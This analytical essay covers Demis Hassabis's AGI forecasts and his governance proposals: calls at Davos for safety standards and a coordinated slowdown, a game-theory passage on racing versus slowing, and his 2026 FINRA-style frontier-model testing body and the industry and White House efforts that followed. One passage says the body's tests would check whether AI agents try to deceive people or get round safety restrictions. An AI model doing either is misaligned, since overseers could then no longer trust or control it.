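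The new target was also in doubt as the year ended. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said that positive pre-clinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry". Three days later, AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) still gave the end of the year as the company's goal. Isomorphic had not announced a trial by early December. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after applying before it can start a trial, so if Isomorphic applied in December, the trial would probably not have its first patient until 2027.

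The missed trial date is weak evidence about his AGI timelines. A first trial depends on toxicology, manufacturing and regulators, and he had qualified the date with "hopefully". If a careful forecaster misses three in ten such dates and an over-optimistic one misses six in ten, a single miss doubles the odds that Hassabis is over-optimistic but leaves plenty of room for doubt. The miss counts slightly more because he ran the company and was looking less than a year ahead, whereas with AGI he has less control and is looking further ahead.

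He also made a harder prediction that came true. In the TIME interview, he said he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carried a $1 million reward. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI about a year and a half later. "Soon" is too vague to score strictly, but this success counts for at least as much as the late drug trial because the prediction was about what AI would be able to do.

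## What he asked governments and laboratories to agree on

Hassabis has coupled his forecasts with requests to governments and rival laboratories. At Davos in 2026 he asked for international safety standards and a slower pace of development. Both depended on countries that were barely cooperating. That July he proposed a body that the United States could start alone to test frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). The body did not exist by early December, though Google had joined two looser efforts.

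### Paris, February 2025

It is unclear whether Hassabis spoke about international rules at Davos in January 2025, but he did a few weeks later at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Axios reported in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that he argued rules for AI had "to be international", because otherwise nations would compete with one another.

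He had no specific plan for achieving this, beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society. He was also pessimistic about international cooperation, and gave climate policy as an example of how badly countries work together. His pessimism proved justified at the summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign even a statement that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments.

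### Davos, January 2026

On stage at the Forum a year later, Hassabis called for an international understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment", meaning requirements that every country and laboratory would accept before releasing a system. He called this "vitally needed", according to the World Economic Forum transcript, but did not say what the standards should contain or who should check compliance.

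Hassabis also thought it might be good to move at a "slightly slower pace" than the laboratories were predicting, and slower even than his own timeline, so that society could prepare. He did not say how much slower, and added that slowing down would require coordination.

He went further that week with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, who asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, in the exchange quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. He then described his old hope for an international equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund jointly. The best researchers would take the last steps to AGI there together, and philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology should be for.

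These ideas need different amounts of agreement. A few countries could adopt minimum standards and let others join later. The pause Chang described would need every major developer to join from the start. A CERN for AI would need governments to pay for it and companies to hand over their most valuable research. In the Forum session, Minton Beddoes called a CERN-like organisation "a million years" from the real world.

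Hassabis's case for all of these proposals begins with the fact that AI crosses borders, so one country's rules cannot protect its people from a system built elsewhere. He believes researchers can solve the technical safety problem if the best of them work on it together and have enough time. A race divides them into competing projects and leaves them less time. He also told Chang that it would be "no use" for one company, one nation or even the whole West to stop unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

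The weakest part of this argument is his confidence that safety is "a very tractable problem". He offered little support for this beyond his faith in human ingenuity, and if safety is harder than he thinks, a slightly slower pace will not be enough. He also understated what one side can do alone. If the leading laboratories slow down, the frontier moves more slowly until a rival catches up, so they can gain roughly as much time as their lead over that rival.

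### "You could just slow down"

Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, objected that support for a universal pause is "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the rivals to agree any time soon. Hassabis had committed to nothing, and in the Forum session he had even said his laboratory was getting used to shipping models "more and more quickly". Wright still trusted him more than Amodei or Altman, because Hassabis had wanted international institutions for years.

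Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. But if Hassabis meant his answer to Chang, he would rather slow down alongside his rivals than race ahead of them, and the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game.

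The difference affects what an agreement has to do. Suppose a laboratory values everyone slowing down at 4 points, racing while its rival slows at 3, everyone racing at 2, and slowing alone at 1. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* + 1 points on average and racing is worth *p* + 2, so it should slow whenever *p* is above one half. If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is worth one point more than slowing whatever the rival does.

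So a sincere public promise has some value in an assurance game, because it raises the rival's estimate of *p*, but it helps little when there are many rivals. If five laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five would keep it would be about 33%. The laboratories would need a way to check on one another, and Hassabis did not offer one at Davos.

After Amodei wished for Hassabis's longer timeline, Minton Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed that advanced chips no longer be sold to China. Without the chips, he argued, China would fall behind, and the remaining race would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work something out.

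She replied that the US government wanted to sell the chips to tie China into American supply chains. Amodei said this might make sense for telecoms equipment, but that with AI it was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing profited from the casings.

The United States can act on his argument without anyone else's consent, but the argument's value depends on how far chip controls hold China back, and later evidence was discouraging. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models, or had obtained top Nvidia chips despite the controls. Nobody knows how much sooner it would have arrived without the controls. His approach is also in tension with Hassabis's, because Hassabis's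 minimum standards need China as a partner, and holding China back gives it less reason to become one.

Hassabis admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and would have to change. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the same Davos meeting that the world was "in the midst of a rupture". At the end of the Forum session, Minton Beddoes said perhaps everyone should hope AGI took longer. The Forum's transcript attributes the reply, "I would prefer that," to Hassabis, but Transformer attributes it to Amodei. Minton Beddoes told them both they could do something about it, and closed the session before either could respond.

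### The standards body he proposed in July

Six months later, on 14 July 2026, Hassabis published a plan after what he called "a bit of a wake-up call". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the US government had used an export-control order in June to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, launched its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

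Hassabis wanted a permanent body to replace such improvised orders, and gave the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as an example. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. In his essay, Hassabis suggested that AI companies should provide most of the new body's funding, because it would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority.

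The body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage the makers of frontier models to publish technical details, protect their systems from hackers, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

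These laboratories would voluntarily share each new model with the body "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was at stake. They could also check whether AI agents tried to deceive people or get round safety restrictions, and whether people could read the model's reasoning. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

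Hassabis's wording, "up to 30 days", sets a maximum, so a laboratory could hand over a model two days before launch and still comply. Kahn's article has "at least 30 days", which would be a minimum and a much stronger demand. The US government was already pressing developers to submit models a month before launch, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

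The body would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and retire those that had become too easy for models. The laboratories would help write the tests at first. Later the body would develop its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier laboratories "if deemed necessary". At Davos he had supported a slowdown in which each laboratory slows only if its rivals do, and this proposal would make a particular institution responsible for coordinating it. Federal oversight could matter because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. But he did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence would justify one, or how the body would make a reluctant laboratory comply. A slowdown also has to restrain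 development, but his tests apply before release, so a company could still use an untested model internally to drive the self-improvement loop, which Hassabis considers risky.

The proposal also reversed the order he had implied at Davos. In January he had said that action by one nation was useless without worldwide agreement on minimum standards. In July he wanted the United States to go first, and hoped that its framework would become a "starting point" for international standards. The two positions are compatible on testing, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American rules. They are harder to reconcile on a slowdown, because a laboratory with no business in the United States could continue at full speed. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) notes that he was writing soon after a group of researchers had published "Plan A",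 which calls for international coordination to delay superintelligence. Hassabis proposed delay only as an emergency measure.

### Rival plans and early support

By then Amodei and Altman had published their own plans, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares with Hassabis's. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

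| Proposed by | Existing model | Who would be in charge | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews, later a condition of US deployment |
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator | A federal agency | Legal power to block a release from the start |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate | A US-led international forum | Access to frontier models and markets |

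Altman's plan is the closest of the three to what Hassabis had asked for at Davos, because it would be international from the beginning.

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory heads before he published the framework. Support came quickly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, Altman and Elon Musk called it "thoughtful", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". According to Kahn, even David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

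### Who pays, and who complies

Critics focused on the funding, since a regulator funded by the industry may go easy on it. FINRA's history gives grounds for concern. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". The consultancy SLCG found that it labelled none in the first year, though at least 13 appeared to qualify.

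Hassabis's proposed AI body would start with less power than FINRA, because laboratories would not have to join at first, whereas most brokers must join FINRA to do business with the public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Hassabis had written only that formal rules "could quickly follow". A board with a majority of independent members would help with conflicts of interest, but the body would still depend on the companies for its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* sensibly argues that such a body's effectiveness would depend on design choices still to be made that summer.

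Smaller companies had the opposite worry, that strict rules would shut them out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier answers part of this complaint, but it does not help a company about to reach the frontier, which would then have to pass tests its largest competitors had helped to write.

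ITPro questioned why foreign companies would submit to an American body, since the only incentive Hassabis gave them was access to the US market. That incentive could be strong for companies that want to sell there. Kahn compares the idea to medicine, where many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions, so an American test could become the world's standard in practice. But he adds that the test would not cover a model that a government built for its own military.

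Open models are harder to control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and run it, and a US sales ban has little effect on a developer that sells nothing in the US. Hassabis had asked in Paris how to stop bad actors from misusing open systems. In July he warned Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. If he is right, the models he most worried about governments losing control of would be among the hardest for his proposed body to control.

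China wanted a different arrangement. In June it had called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, and in July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that no single country should dominate the technology. China was also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. These positions make Beijing less likely to accept standards written in Washington, though Hassabis had left open how the later international agreement would be negotiated.

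In October, according to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that lawmakers who rush to regulate a technology before people understand it will almost certainly get it wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. His warning is consistent with his July plan, which keeps testing voluntary until the tests are shown to work. It fits less well with his forecast, in the same interview, that AGI is two to three years away. That would leave a body that has not yet been founded little time to develop reliable tests, make them compulsory and persuade other countries to adopt them.

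### What exists in December 2026

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body running "before year-end". 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled amid opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took matters further.

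The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for slower AI development. Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported his call. The willingness among rivals that Chang had asked Hassabis to imagine in January now partly existed among American laboratories, but they still had no way to check on one another and no agreement with China. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

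On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to found a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors.

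This plan keeps the industry funding and self-regulation that Hassabis's critics disliked, but drops the federal oversight that was meant to balance them. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small US government office that already does some testing. The first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. The companies had not announced a launch by early December. If they open the authority by 31 December, they will meet Hassabis's deadline, but the body will be weaker than the one he proposed.

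On 29 September the White House instead announced a voluntary accord with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force published a schedule it had agreed with the companies.

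By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

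The accord improves on the laboratories' own plan by including Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the earlier regulator. But its "minimum internal standards" fall far short of the minimum safety standards Hassabis asked for at Davos. Each company adopts its own, so even the six may not share a common minimum, and the standards don't bind laboratories in China. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight of frontier AI, but by early December they had not agreed on shared rules for releasing a model.
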